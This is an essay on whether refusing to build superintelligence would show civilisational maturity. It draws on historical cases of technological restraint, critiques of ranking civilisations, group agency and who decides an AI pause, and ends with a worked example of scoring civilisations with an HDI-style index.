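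The decision also does not seem timid, because the government had to pay to defend a dangerous land frontier with the Mongols. Its worst effect was that China lost the ability to build and sail a great fleet. Officials destroyed or hid the logs of the voyages, and the shipwrights eventually died. When Portuguese warships entered the Indian Ocean in 1498, a Ming emperor who wanted to send such a fleet to meet them would have had to start almost from the beginning.

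### Three modern refusals

The Old Order Amish, a Christian people who number about 400,000 in North America, decide more openly which technologies to use. Each local church of a few dozen families has rules about work, dress and machines, which its members reaffirm twice a year. They ask how a device would affect family and community life. In the early twentieth century, many churches rejected telephones in the home because they thought calls would replace visits, but they later let several families share one in an outdoor shed. Most forbid members to own a car but allow them to ride in one. Outsiders can observe these decisions, whereas Gandhi had no evidence that India's ancestors had considered machinery and rejected it.

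Amish children bear part of the burden, because they usually leave school at about fourteen and most professions are then closed to them. They choose as young adults whether to join the church, and the great majority do, although the church may shun people who join and later leave. The Amish can also refuse a great deal safely because their neighbours don't. They use hospitals and medicines that other people developed, and other people defend the country they live in, whereas humanity as a whole has no outsiders to rely on.

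Far more powerful governments renounced biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The United States gave up little, since it still had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap substitute for them.

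The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Carlsmith cites the programme as a warning about treaties without effective inspection. The government's promise to give up these weapons was a very poor guide to Soviet maturity.

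In *What if we just…didn’t build AGI*, Sharpe (2025) uses biological weapons as evidence that people can refuse a dangerous technology. Carl Shulman, who has long studied the risks of AI, commented beneath the post that a pause by the United States alone would be like NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. Another reader replied that China might slow down too, because it partly relied on copying American models. Shulman agreed that this could happen but still expected the gap between the two countries to narrow, leaving less time for safety work when it mattered most. Nixon could give up biological weapons first because the United States had another deterrent, but a country that gave up advanced AI alone might not have one.

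Dozens of countries outlawed the cloning of babies before anyone had done it. They acted after Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Many people found the idea of cloning babies repugnant, and it was clearly unsafe, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. The bans deny some infertile people a way to have a genetically related child. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby in the nearly thirty years since Dolly was announced. But few people want one, so banning cloning takes much less self-control than banning superintelligence would.

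### Technologies that nobody built

A few famous cases could easily mislead, so researchers have begun to collect more. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared an AI disaster often dismissed slowing AI down without much thought. AI Impacts, the research group she co-founded, looks for what it calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because of harms that would fall mainly on others.

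AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up in three cases:

| Technology | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials, for Covid-19 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives |

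In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts attributes the lack of such trials partly to ethics boards, which face criticism if a volunteer dies but not if a vaccine arrives late. If its estimate of the resulting deaths is even roughly right, well-meaning restraint led to an enormous loss of life. The people who held back were thinking about others, but much more about the few volunteers they might harm than the many people they might save.

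Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further investigation. His 2022 essay *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* describes some of them. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States never built it.

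Many of Maas's other examples have little to do with wisdom. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas also includes a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa, which the historians Enomoto cites would dispute. The list is good evidence that people often don't build things they could have built, but weaker evidence that good judgement is the reason.

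Maas argues that we probably underestimate how often states show restraint, because the weapons they built are better remembered than the projects they cancelled. When a state decides against a weapon because of the risk, later observers often assume that the weapon would never have worked.

### The cost of blocking

Robin Hanson, who objected to Ord's long reflection, thinks history counts heavily against restraint. In *This time is always different* (2026), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that people who feared a big change have often blocked it in some large region for a time, and that those regions have on average done quite badly. He also argues that nearly every big change is unprecedented in some respect, so AI's novelty alone does not make it an exception. He would need concrete reasons to expect AI to turn out unusually badly before treating it as one.

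Hanson's post names no blocked technologies, and readers asked for examples. A reply on Overcoming Bias offered nuclear energy as the classic example, but the United States still has 94 reactors, and the main complaint is that it could have built many more. Another commenter suggested that opponents of a change usually win when they are right, in which case the change never happens. A successful refusal therefore leaves less evidence than a foolish one, since nobody can point to the cities that Teller's bomb would have destroyed. This gap in the evidence is a reason to distrust Hanson's average, though it doesn't show that most refusals are wise.

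Another objection is that his evidence comes from regions, while an AI pause could be global. Regional cases probably exaggerate the danger of falling behind rivals and understate the loss of knowledge. Japan suffered for its old-fashioned weapons because Americans arrived with better ones, and a global pause would leave nobody ahead. But Japan could also buy modern guns from abroad once it wanted them. If everyone stopped, nobody could copy a discovery from a country that had carried on, and no outsiders could show people what they were missing.

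Hanson also says that no committee has ever had the power to hold back a big change until it judged the change to be good, and then allowed it. Smaller examples exist. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. In 2014 the United States stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous, then resumed in 2017 under a new review system. Hanson could fairly reply that a global AI pause would be far harder to manage, since both of these pauses were narrow and nobody needed worldwide powers to enforce them. But they do show that experts can stop, make rules and start again.

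He adds that we would learn little during a pause, because we learn about AI mostly by using it. This is a stronger argument against stopping all AI than against stopping only the development of new models, which would still let people study existing ones.

### What separates the cases

The five historical cases differ in ways that matter more than the size of what people gave up.

| Case | Did people know what they were giving up? | Did those affected share in the choice? | Could they reverse it? | Did they keep the ability? |
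|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | They knew the guns of 1600, but not later ones | Partly, through an informal agreement | Yes, but slowly | Only for old designs |
| Ming fleets | They knew the cost, but not what ocean trade would become | No, the court decided | With great difficulty | Mostly not |
| Amish rules | Yes, from watching their neighbours | Adult members did, but children did not | Yes | Yes, they can buy the devices |
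| Biological weapons | Largely | Through governments | Yes, by leaving the convention | Largely |
| Human cloning | In outline | Through governments | Yes | Probably, but nobody has tried |

Giving up a technology shows restraint rather than ignorance only if people know what they are giving up. The Amish can see what cars have done to other towns, but nobody can visit a world with superintelligence to find out what it is like. A civilisation deciding whether to build it would have to rely on theory and on experience with weaker systems, whichever choice it made.

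Restraint differs from domination in that the people affected share in the decision. Häggström would require a majority of humanity to consent before anyone risks launching superintelligence. A ban would also impose a risk on people who might have lived longer with superintelligence, so supporters of a ban should want similar consent.

The other two conditions allow people to correct a mistake, but they can also make restraint less reliable, because a country that keeps its laboratories and experts can cheat more easily. The Soviet Union, for example, never really stopped its work on biological weapons. If governments destroyed every advanced chip and the factories that make them, a ban would be easier to trust but much harder to undo. Keeping the chips under inspection would let governments both trust a ban and undo it, if the inspectors could be sure of finding them all.

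A choice can meet all four conditions and still be foolish. A well-informed people could vote to give up a safe vaccine, keep the recipe and let thousands die before changing their minds. The conditions help show whether people really chose restraint and chose it for themselves, but whether the choice was mature also depends on whether they had good reasons for it.

### Declining what one cannot do

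Not building a technology shows restraint only if a civilisation could build it, or at least has a real chance of becoming able to. A civilisation without superintelligence might have refused to build it or might have been unable to, and the two cases would look alike from a distance.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, so it didn't give them up because it was unable to make them. Its motives are less clear, since the white government was about to lose power. A civilisation could not safely prove its ability in the same way by building a superintelligence. If the danger is that people would lose control, building one would expose them to that danger, and they might not be able to dismantle it afterwards.

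Cloning is a closer comparison. Nobody has cloned a person, but in 2018 Chinese scientists announced the birth of two cloned monkeys, so someone probably could. Similar evidence might exist for superintelligence. Researchers could point to years of steady progress, systems just short of the forbidden level and the many companies that wanted to continue. Governments would hardly spend billions enforcing a ban on something they thought was impossible. But later generations might still conclude that progress would have stalled anyway, which is the mistake Maas thinks people make about cancelled weapons.

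Having an ability is also different from being able to acquire it. Someone who knows French and stays silent has an ability they aren't using, while someone who could learn it in two years doesn't have the ability yet. If governments banned superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it, humanity would be like the person who hasn't learned French. On the capability view, humanity really would be less capable, because it would lack the knowledge as well as the machine.

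On the broad view, the lack of proof matters less. In "An Essay Concerning Human Understanding" (1689), John Locke imagines a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. The man doesn't know he is locked in and is glad to stay. Locke says he stays willingly, even though he isn't free to go. Similarly, if people believed they could build superintelligence and decided against it after careful thought, the decision could show prudence even if the project would have failed. There would be a record of what they believed, how they decided and what they were prepared to lose.

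That record would be more convincing if the civilisation had come close to building superintelligence before it stopped. A civilisation that banned computers in 1950 could hardly claim to have resisted temptation, because it would barely have understood what it was giving up. One that stopped a few months before building superintelligence would have a much better claim, but it would also have run a much greater risk of building it by accident.

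## Is it legitimate to rank civilisations at all?

Anyone who calls a civilisation mature or immature for holding back from superintelligence is ranking civilisations. In the nineteenth century, Europeans and Americans ranked the world's peoples in much the same way and used the results to justify ruling those they put at the bottom. Many anthropologists and philosophers have concluded that such rankings are meaningless or too dangerous to use.

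### How Europeans ranked the world

The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan published one of the best-known scales in "Ancient Society" (1877). He thought that all peoples climb from savagery through barbarism to civilisation, though not at the same speed, and he marked the stages mainly by inventions. In his scheme, a people left savagery when it learned to make pottery and became civilised when it began to write with an alphabet. Morgan classed most Polynesians as savages because they made no pottery, although they had crossed thousands of miles of open ocean without instruments. He classed the Incas as barbarians because they had no writing, although they governed millions of people.

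John Stuart Mill had already proposed judging societies by whether they can improve through free and equal discussion, rather than by their inventions. In "On Liberty" (1859), he argues that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, but he applies this rule only to people "in the maturity of their faculties". He excludes children and, for the same reason, societies in which "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", meaning under age. Until a people can improve through discussion, he thinks the best it can hope for is a good despot, such as the Mughal emperor Akbar. He considers despotism over "barbarians" legitimate if the ruler aims to improve them and succeeds.

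Mill had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, so this was more than a theoretical point. His comparison with children fails on the most important point, which is who decides when they have come of age. The law sets the date in advance for a child, and good parents look forward to it, but a colony's rulers decide for themselves when it is ready, and they lose power and revenue if they decide that it is. Mill's condition that despotism must really improve people would be a safeguard only if somebody other than the despot checked whether it had been met.

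His test is a version of the broad view, because it depends on how people reason together and not on what they can build. Adding wisdom or good judgement to the definition of maturity therefore does not stop people from using it to justify conquest.

International lawyers turned similar judgements into conditions for membership of international society, which they called the standard of civilisation. Nobody ever codified it, according to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, but Gerrit Gong reconstructed it in a book of 1984. Fidler (2001), in *The Return of the Standard of Civilization*, gives Gong's six conditions. A country had to:

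- guarantee basic rights to foreigners, as Western countries understood them
- have a bureaucracy able to run the state and organise its defence
- have Western-style courts and written laws
- maintain diplomatic relations
- obey international law
- follow Western customs and norms.

Western powers forced countries that fell short to sign treaties, called capitulations, that exempted Western residents from local law. If a British merchant in Shanghai assaulted a Chinese shopkeeper, a British court tried him. Gong, quoted in E-International Relations' *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies*, compares international society to a club that sets conditions for new members. But a club leaves people alone if they don't apply, and China had not sought to join international society when British warships forced it to open its ports in the 1840s.

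Japan satisfied the standard sooner than other Asian countries. It adopted new legal codes, and in July 1894 Britain agreed to give up its courts there. By then Japan had imposed courts of the same kind on Korea, which it annexed in 1910. In 1906, just after Japan had defeated Russia in Manchuria, the Japanese art scholar Kakuzo Okakura complained bitterly in *The Book of Tea* that Westerners had thought Japan barbarous while it practised the gentle arts of peace, and called it civilised once it began to slaughter people on the battlefield. He said he would rather remain a barbarian if civilisation depended on "the gruesome glory of war".

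This is a little unfair, because Britain signed the treaty of 1894 before Japan had won a modern war. But Western governments accepted Japan as a great power only after it had beaten China and Russia. Okakura also compares civilisations himself. He thinks the West has gained expansion but become restless, while the East has created a harmony that is weak against aggression. He recalls that Asian writers used to describe Europeans as having bushy tails and eating newborn babies, so the contempt was mutual, although for most of the nineteenth century only the West had the warships to act on it.

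In *Machines as the Measure of Men*, the historian Michael Adas (1989) traces how technology became Europe's main standard of comparison, using five centuries of European writing about Africa, India and China. Early travellers mostly judged other peoples by their religion. A review in World History Connected explains that no European state could then match Chinese shipbuilding or Indian cotton, so visitors who wanted to feel superior pointed to religion or to the particular technologies in which Europe led, such as weapons. By the eighteenth century, Europeans relied increasingly on science and technology in general. India Environment Portal's *Machines, not humans, still define civilisation* attributes this change largely to people being able to demonstrate technical superiority. They could race a steamship against a sailing ship, for example, but had no similar way to prove that their religion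 was the true one.

The capability view has the same attraction today, and Adas's history shows two ways it can mislead. Europeans took their lead in machinery as evidence that they were superior in everything else. They also helped create the gap they were measuring, because colonial policies restricted the spread of scientific knowledge. If administrators don't teach a people engineering because they believe that people can't master it, there will be few engineers among them, and the administrators will think they were right.

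The First World War shook Europeans' faith in machines as a measure of human worth, though many Americans kept theirs. The standard of civilisation collapsed after 1945, when nearly all peoples gained the right to govern themselves. Traces of it remain, such as the reference in the Statute of the International Court of Justice to principles "recognized by civilized nations". Fidler argues that the standard itself has returned, because governments and international organisations now use international law to spread liberal institutions. But a ban on torture that binds every country, including those that wrote it, is very different from a treaty that exempts British merchants from Chinese law.

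### Lévi-Strauss, Nisbet and the critics of progress

People have misused rankings of civilisations, but the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss thought the rankings themselves were also flawed, because the order changes with the criterion. He made this argument in *Race et Histoire* (1952), a booklet for a UNESCO series against racism. If we rank societies by energy per person, as Leslie White did, the United States comes first, Europe second, and most African and Asian societies trail. If we rank them by how well they cope with the harshest environments, the Inuit and the Bedouin come first. Aboriginal Australians lead in the organisation of the family, with marriage rules so intricate that Lévi-Strauss had asked the mathematician André Weil to work out the algebra of one system.

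Lévi-Strauss also explains why other societies can seem to stand still. A train passenger can see into a train moving alongside at a similar speed, but a train heading in another direction is only a blur. Similarly, we notice change mostly in societies that are moving in our own direction. Every society has a past of roughly the same length, full of people who invented, fought and loved, even if nobody wrote it down. He concludes that no people is still in its childhood.

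Lévi-Strauss's examples prove that nobody can rank civilisations without choosing a criterion, but not that every criterion suits every question. The Inuit are better than Parisians at surviving an Arctic winter, and Parisians can agree. Someone who defines maturity clearly can make the same kind of comparison, though others may reject the definition. Lévi-Strauss accepts that humanity has obviously progressed since its origins, and denies only that this progress moves in a straight line. He compares humanity to a knight in chess, which can always go forward but never in a constant direction, and to a player who throws several dice and may lose on one what they gain on another.

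The booklet led to a bitter exchange with the writer Roger Caillois, whom Lopes Williams calls a colonial apologist. Caillois argued that the West was superior because it alone had produced anthropologists, who take a serious interest in other cultures. This interest is admirable, but Caillois's argument also illustrates Lévi-Strauss's point, since he had found another criterion by which his own civilisation came first.

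Robert Nisbet, an American sociologist, objected to the idea that civilisations grow. In *Social Change and History*, Nisbet (1969) observes that nobody has ever seen one grow, decay or die. We see wars, migrations, new laws, and generations that keep some of their parents' customs and change others. To call this growth is to add that the changes, like those in an acorn, come from within, build on one another, cannot be reversed, pass through stages, and lead towards an end that was there from the beginning. According to a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Nisbet objected most to the belief that one stage of a society produces the next, as in an organism.

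Nisbet's best example is Rome. He thinks it would probably have lasted at least another thousand years, whatever its internal condition, if not for events far beyond its borders. People who talk about Rome's old age look instead for a disease inside it, such as corruption or luxury.

We can tell that an oak is young because we have seen fully grown ones. Nobody has seen a fully grown civilisation, so we cannot tell whether humanity in 2026 is young, middle-aged or old. Sagan's phrase "technological adolescence" is therefore too comforting. Nearly all teenagers in rich countries reach adulthood, usually with adults to look after them, but humanity has no guardians and we know of no other civilisation that has gone through such a stage.

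Bostrom's concept of technological maturity avoids part of the problem because he defines it by what is feasible, not by what an adult civilisation looks like. But the word "maturity" still suggests that a civilisation is meant to reach the maximum and is stunted if it stops earlier. His definition supports neither idea. If he had called the same condition "maximum capability", few people would think a civilisation had to reach it to grow up.

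Critics of the idea of progress are more concerned with what people have used it to justify. McCarthy (2009) argues that it helped colonial powers answer doubts about their right to rule. Europeans who believed in liberty could justify denying it to Indians or Africans by claiming that these peoples were at an earlier stage of the same development and could have their freedom later. In the United States, theories of biological inferiority gradually gave way to theories about backward cultures, which kept the same people at the bottom.

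But McCarthy doesn't want to abandon the idea of development, which he considers both dangerous and necessary. *Historical Time and Moral Universalism* (Fritsch, 2012) describes his main worry as moral and political advances falling behind global capitalism. This is close to Sagan's fear that power is growing faster than wisdom, and it shows how hard it is to do without some notion of moral development. A review of *Race, Empire, and the Idea of Human Development* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that McCarthy still thinks poorer countries have no choice but to modernise. The reviewer argues that they have a right not to industrialise, even if using it would often be unwise.

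The philosopher Amy Allen is more sceptical. According to LSE's *The End of Progress* (2017), a review of her book, she thinks critical theorists such as Jürgen Habermas have failed to deal properly with empire because of their Eurocentric commitments. She distinguishes progress as a claim about the past from progress as a goal for the future. She distrusts the claim that modern Europe is the product of moral progress, because it makes Europeans the judges of everyone else, but thinks people can still work towards a better society.

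The history of empire is a good reason to distrust the judgement that one civilisation is more mature than another when the person making it stands to gain, as Mill's employers did. It does not prove that every such judgement is false, because an idea can be true even if tyrants find it useful.

### Comparing without a ladder

The usual objection to rejecting all comparison between societies is that it would rule out condemning slavery. If we may judge a society only by standards it accepts, we cannot criticise ancient Athens for keeping slaves. We could not criticise the British Empire either, since most of Britain's rulers approved of it. Critics of empire therefore need some standards that apply across cultures. The American Anthropological Association faced this difficulty in 1947, when it warned the United Nations against basing a declaration of human rights on Western values, arguing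 that standards are relative to cultures. In 1999 it adopted its own declaration in support of human rights.

It is also unclear whose standards count as a society's. Enslaved Athenians probably viewed slavery differently from their owners, so a relativist who consults only the owners is siding with them against the people they enslaved.

This reply supports moral judgements about practices, but not a ranking of whole civilisations. Someone can say that Athenian slavery was wrong without saying that the Athenians were like children or that Persia ought to have governed them. Morgan's scale went wrong partly because it combined everything a people did into one position, so a people without pottery ranked low however good its seamanship or laws were.

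The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi describes progress without assuming a final stage. In books such as "Critique of Forms of Life" (2014), she treats a way of life as an attempt to solve problems, including problems it has created itself. A society progresses when it learns from its failures, and regresses when it blocks its own learning. Suppose a factory poisons a town's river and people fall ill. The townspeople learn from this if they investigate, change how the factory works and then check the water. If the council forbids doctors to talk about the illness, it makes learning harder, even if the factory becomes more profitable.

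This resembles Toynbee's account of growth, but Jaeggi is clearer about what to look for, which is whether people can describe the problem, try a solution and revise it. A police state, however, might learn very efficiently how to prevent strikes. Jaeggi could answer that this solves the government's problem and not the workers'. But we need a moral judgement about whose troubles count before we can say that the workers' problem is the one that matters. Her account makes progress less dependent on any one culture's ideals, but it still relies on values.

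In "The Idea of Justice" (2009), the economist Amartya Sen shows that we can often compare two things without knowing what the best possible thing would be. We don't need to know that Everest is the highest mountain to compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. Similarly, people can agree that a country became more just when it abolished slavery, even if they disagree about what a perfectly just country would be like.

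Sen's point partly answers Nisbet, because we could call one civilisation more mature than another without having seen a fully mature one. It doesn't help someone who says a civilisation must reach a certain level to be mature at all, since they still have to explain why the threshold is there. Mountains are also unusually easy to compare, because only their height matters. When several qualities matter, some pairs may have no ranking.

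### From peoples to possible futures

The AI debate seems to escape most of these objections. Someone who says that a permanent ban on superintelligence would leave humanity immature is comparing two futures of the whole species, so they aren't ranking one people above another. Nisbet himself thinks the metaphor of growth does little harm when we apply it to mankind or civilisation as a whole, and that we can hardly think about such abstractions without it. He objects when scholars use it to explain what happens to particular peoples over particular periods.

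Lévi-Strauss's point still applies, because how we rank futures also depends on the criterion. Suppose humanity could choose between a future with superintelligence, in which it uses a thousand times as much energy as now but speaks only one language, and a future without it, in which it uses far less energy but has hundreds of living cultures. White would have preferred the first, whereas Lévi-Strauss, who warned that human societies may need a certain amount of diversity, would probably have hesitated.

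Ranking futures on a scale can also revive the ranking of peoples. If using more energy would make humanity more mature in 2100 than in 2026, it is hard to see why it doesn't also make Americans more mature than Indians, who use much less energy per person. Supporters of the capability view may not want to draw this conclusion, but they need a reason to reject it. Mill's test has the same problem, because some countries are more open to free discussion than others.

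Some criteria apply only to the whole world. Frank and colleagues define a mature technosphere by how people manage their combined effect on the planet, so the term doesn't apply to a single country. Ord's existential security is similar, since no country can be secure against the destruction of humanity while the rest of the world is not. Criteria of this kind are better suited to discussing humanity's maturity without ranking its peoples.

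Even then, somebody may use maturity to decide which countries can have advanced AI. When Amodei argued in January for denying chips to China, he objected to what an authoritarian government might do with powerful AI. Many Chinese people might share that fear, which is different from the nineteenth-century belief that the Chinese were backward. China is also stronger than it was in 1842, and can now make its own chips and bargain with the United States as an equal. But the arrangement resembles the standard of civilisation in one respect, because those who already have the technology set the conditions for getting it, judge who meets them and profit from keeping others out.

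One way to tell a safety rule from a rule of privilege is to ask whether those who impose it accept it themselves. A limit on training dangerous models that applied equally to American and Chinese laboratories, with inspectors in both, would pass this test. Most capitulations would have failed it, because no Western country would have let a Chinese consul try Chinese residents there under Chinese law. A global ban on superintelligence could pass the test and still be unfair. It would do the most harm to people who are poor or ill now and might have gained most from cheaper goods and medicines, while rich countries kept their wealth.

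### Can humanity be mature?

When we compare humanity's futures, we treat humanity as one thing. That is harmless if we are only measuring its energy use. It is less obvious that humanity can be prudent, patient or restrained, as Ord's account requires, because only something that makes decisions can have these qualities.

In "Group Agency" (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain when a group can be an agent in its own right. Like any other agent, it must have goals and beliefs about the world, and it must be able to act on its goals in light of those beliefs. A company can do this through its board and staff, but a crowd leaving a stadium cannot, even though each person in it knows where they are going.

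A group must also keep its beliefs reasonably consistent, which is surprisingly difficult. Suppose three governments agree that they should sign a treaty to pause AI if and only if the danger is serious and other countries would comply.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would others keep the treaty? | Should we sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government B | Yes | No | No |
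| Government C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each government is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for signing and a majority still refuses to sign. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that any voting rule will sometimes give inconsistent results if it must accept any consistent set of opinions, give every member equal weight, treat all the questions alike and always answer each one. The three governments could vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever follows, but they would then sign a treaty that two of them oppose. A group that wants to be a coherent agent may therefore have to act on conclusions that most of its members reject, and it needs institutions strong enough to make them comply.

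On most subjects, humanity has no such institutions. Someone who says that humanity is racing recklessly towards superintelligence is describing a few companies and governments. A schoolteacher in Peru has done nothing reckless and cannot stop them.

Humanity does come close to being an agent in its treatment of the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Panels of scientists regularly report on the atmosphere, and the members have agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage it. If they cannot reach a consensus on tighter limits for chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone, provided it includes most of the rich countries and most of the developing ones. In this one area, humanity has something like beliefs, a goal and the means to act, and it could presumably acquire them in others.

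Some kinds of maturity don't require an agent. Foresters call a forest mature although it decides nothing, and the capability view can treat humanity the same way. Restraint does require an agent. Humanity would be holding back if governments weighed the evidence together, agreed to stop and kept the power to reconsider. It would not be holding back if superintelligence was never built because investors lost interest and a hundred governments separately failed to fund it.

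But an agent is not necessarily wise. If humanity has to become an agent before it can have virtues, becoming one would also make it capable of vices. The easiest way to give a group consistent beliefs is to let one person decide everything, and a world dictatorship would make humanity a very effective agent. Humanity could then be cruel or reckless in a way that eight billion disorganised people cannot.

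### Who would decide?

In response to the abuses of empire, McCarthy argues that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it as an equal. Both superintelligence and a permanent ban on it would affect everyone alive, but at present very few people have a say. Six American companies signed the White House accord in September, and the hotline for reporting incidents connects two governments. The United States and China have about 1.75 billion of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. If they agreed to pause or to go ahead, nearly four-fifths of humanity would have no part in the decision, even if every American and Chinese citizen approved.

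A worldwide vote would be fairer, but people would first have to agree how to count it. If each country had one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, countries with less than a tenth of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. If each person had one vote, India and China together would have more than a third of the votes.

How disagreement is settled matters even more, because countries cannot each make their own choice about superintelligence. A country that dislikes railways can refuse to build them and let its neighbours decide for themselves. But if superintelligence could kill everyone, a country cannot avoid the danger by refusing to build it, and an effective worldwide ban would stop even the countries that wanted it. A rule requiring every country's consent would probably prevent humanity from ever building superintelligence, but it would probably also prevent a ban.

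Häggström's principle of consent seems to require a majority of humanity for either a launch or a ban. There might be no majority for either, and a launch would still either happen or not. It would then make sense to prefer whichever course people could more easily correct later. A pause that ended on a fixed date unless a new vote extended it would leave the next generation free to choose, whereas a launch that went wrong might leave nobody to choose. But even such a pause could not be undone for the people who died during it.

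Somebody must also judge when humanity is ready. Mill left a similar judgement to colonial rulers, who had an interest in saying "not yet". An authority enforcing a ban on AI would have the same incentive if it stood to lose its powers when the ban ended. An AI company has the opposite incentive, because it earns nothing from a model it cannot release. The two conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence* avoid both problems in principle, but they do not specify which scientists must agree or which public must approve. If most of the scientists worked for AI companies and the only public consulted was American, the rest of the world would have good reason to object.

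## Could civilisational maturity be measured?

Whoever decided when humanity was ready for superintelligence would need a way to assess its readiness. Suppose the broad view is right and the moral objections to ranking civilisations allow some comparisons. To measure maturity, researchers would have to define it, choose observable indicators, decide how much each one counts, and choose a rule for combining them. They would also have to check that the resulting score tracks maturity and not something else, such as wealth.

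An index cannot settle what civilisational maturity means. Gandhi and Toynbee would want different indicators, and data could not show which of them was right. But building an index forces people to be specific. For example, someone who says that maturity is mostly wisdom, with some power, has to state how much weight each gets.

### The Human Development Index

The best model is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq created it to challenge judging countries by income alone. Amartya Sen helped him, although Sen doubted at first that one crude number could capture much about people's lives. Haq thought only a single number could draw attention away from national income. Ian Morris later adapted the approach for an index in *The Measure of Civilization*.

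The HDI combines health, education and income. For each indicator, UNDP sets a lowest and a highest value, and a country's score is the share of the distance between them that it has covered:

score = (actual value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through the example of Benin:

| Indicator | Lowest value | Highest value | Benin, 2023 | Score |
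|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 20 years | 85 years | 60.8 years | 0.628 |
| Schooling a child can expect | 0 years | 18 years | 10.4 years | 0.578 |
| Schooling the average adult has had | 0 years | 15 years | 3.2 years | 0.213 |
| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 |

UNDP uses the logarithm of income, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. It averages the two schooling scores to get 0.396 for education, then multiplies the three dimensions together and takes the cube root:

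HDI = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) ≈ 0.515.

Income above $75,000 per person adds nothing to a country's HDI, and nine countries were past that ceiling in 2023. A measure of maturity would need a ceiling for capability too. If that ceiling were the ability to feed everyone and deflect asteroids, superintelligence would earn a civilisation no extra points. If it were technological maturity, giving up superintelligence might greatly lower a civilisation's score, though nobody could calculate by how much, since nobody knows where the maximum lies. Whoever set the ceiling would therefore largely decide how a permanent ban affected the score.

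Until 2010 UNDP used the arithmetic mean of the three scores. *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010) proposed the geometric mean instead, and UNDP adopted it that year. The two means differ most when a country does very badly on one dimension. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an arithmetic mean of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. People who hold the broad view have a good reason to prefer the geometric mean, because it would score Bostrom's rich world of unconscious machines at zero if that world had no wisdom or self-government at all.

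Any index that combines income with life expectancy puts an implicit price on a year of life, which is the extra income that would keep the score the same if people lived a year less. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), the economist Martin Ravallion, who then directed research at the World Bank, calculated that the 2010 formula valued a year of life at about $9,000 in the richest countries and 51 cents in Zimbabwe. A policy that shortened the average Zimbabwean's life by a year would have raised the country's score if it had also raised average income by 52 cents. Zimbabwe's income was barely above the lowest value on the scale, so its income score was close to zero and a few cents raised it by a large proportion.

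The same calculation for Benin, using the 2023 figures, gives a less shocking result. Average income would have to rise from $3,806 to about $4,170 to make up for a lost year of life. Ravallion's *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010) found the opposite fault in education, where the HDI valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

Francisco Rodriguez, defending the HDI, replied that these prices were irrelevant to the index and that even calculating them was incorrect. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion found this puzzling, because Rodriguez also agreed that the old formula was flawed in how it let one dimension substitute for another. Ravallion seems right, since the point of changing the formula was to change the trade-offs. But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* found that the type of index Ravallion proposed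 has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produces less sensible rankings.

An index of maturity would contain similar trade-off rates, such as how much extra power makes up for a given loss of self-government. People who disagree about an AI pause disagree about this trade-off, so the index's makers should publish its rates along with its scores.

### Three imaginary civilisations

Suppose that researchers have somehow scored three civilisations out of ten for capability, restraint and self-government.

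| | Capability | Restraint | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 |

B beats C on every dimension, so B is more mature than C whatever the weights, as long as each dimension counts for something. A is much more powerful than B but worse at everything else, so their order depends on the weights. If capability has weight *w* and the other two dimensions share the rest equally, the arithmetic means are

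A: 9*w* + 3.5(1 − *w*) = 3.5 + 5.5*w*

B: 6*w* + 6.5(1 − *w*) = 6.5 − 0.5*w*.

A comes out ahead only if *w* is more than a half.

| Weight of capability | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 5.4 | B, C, A |
| 1/3 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.3 | B, then A and C level |
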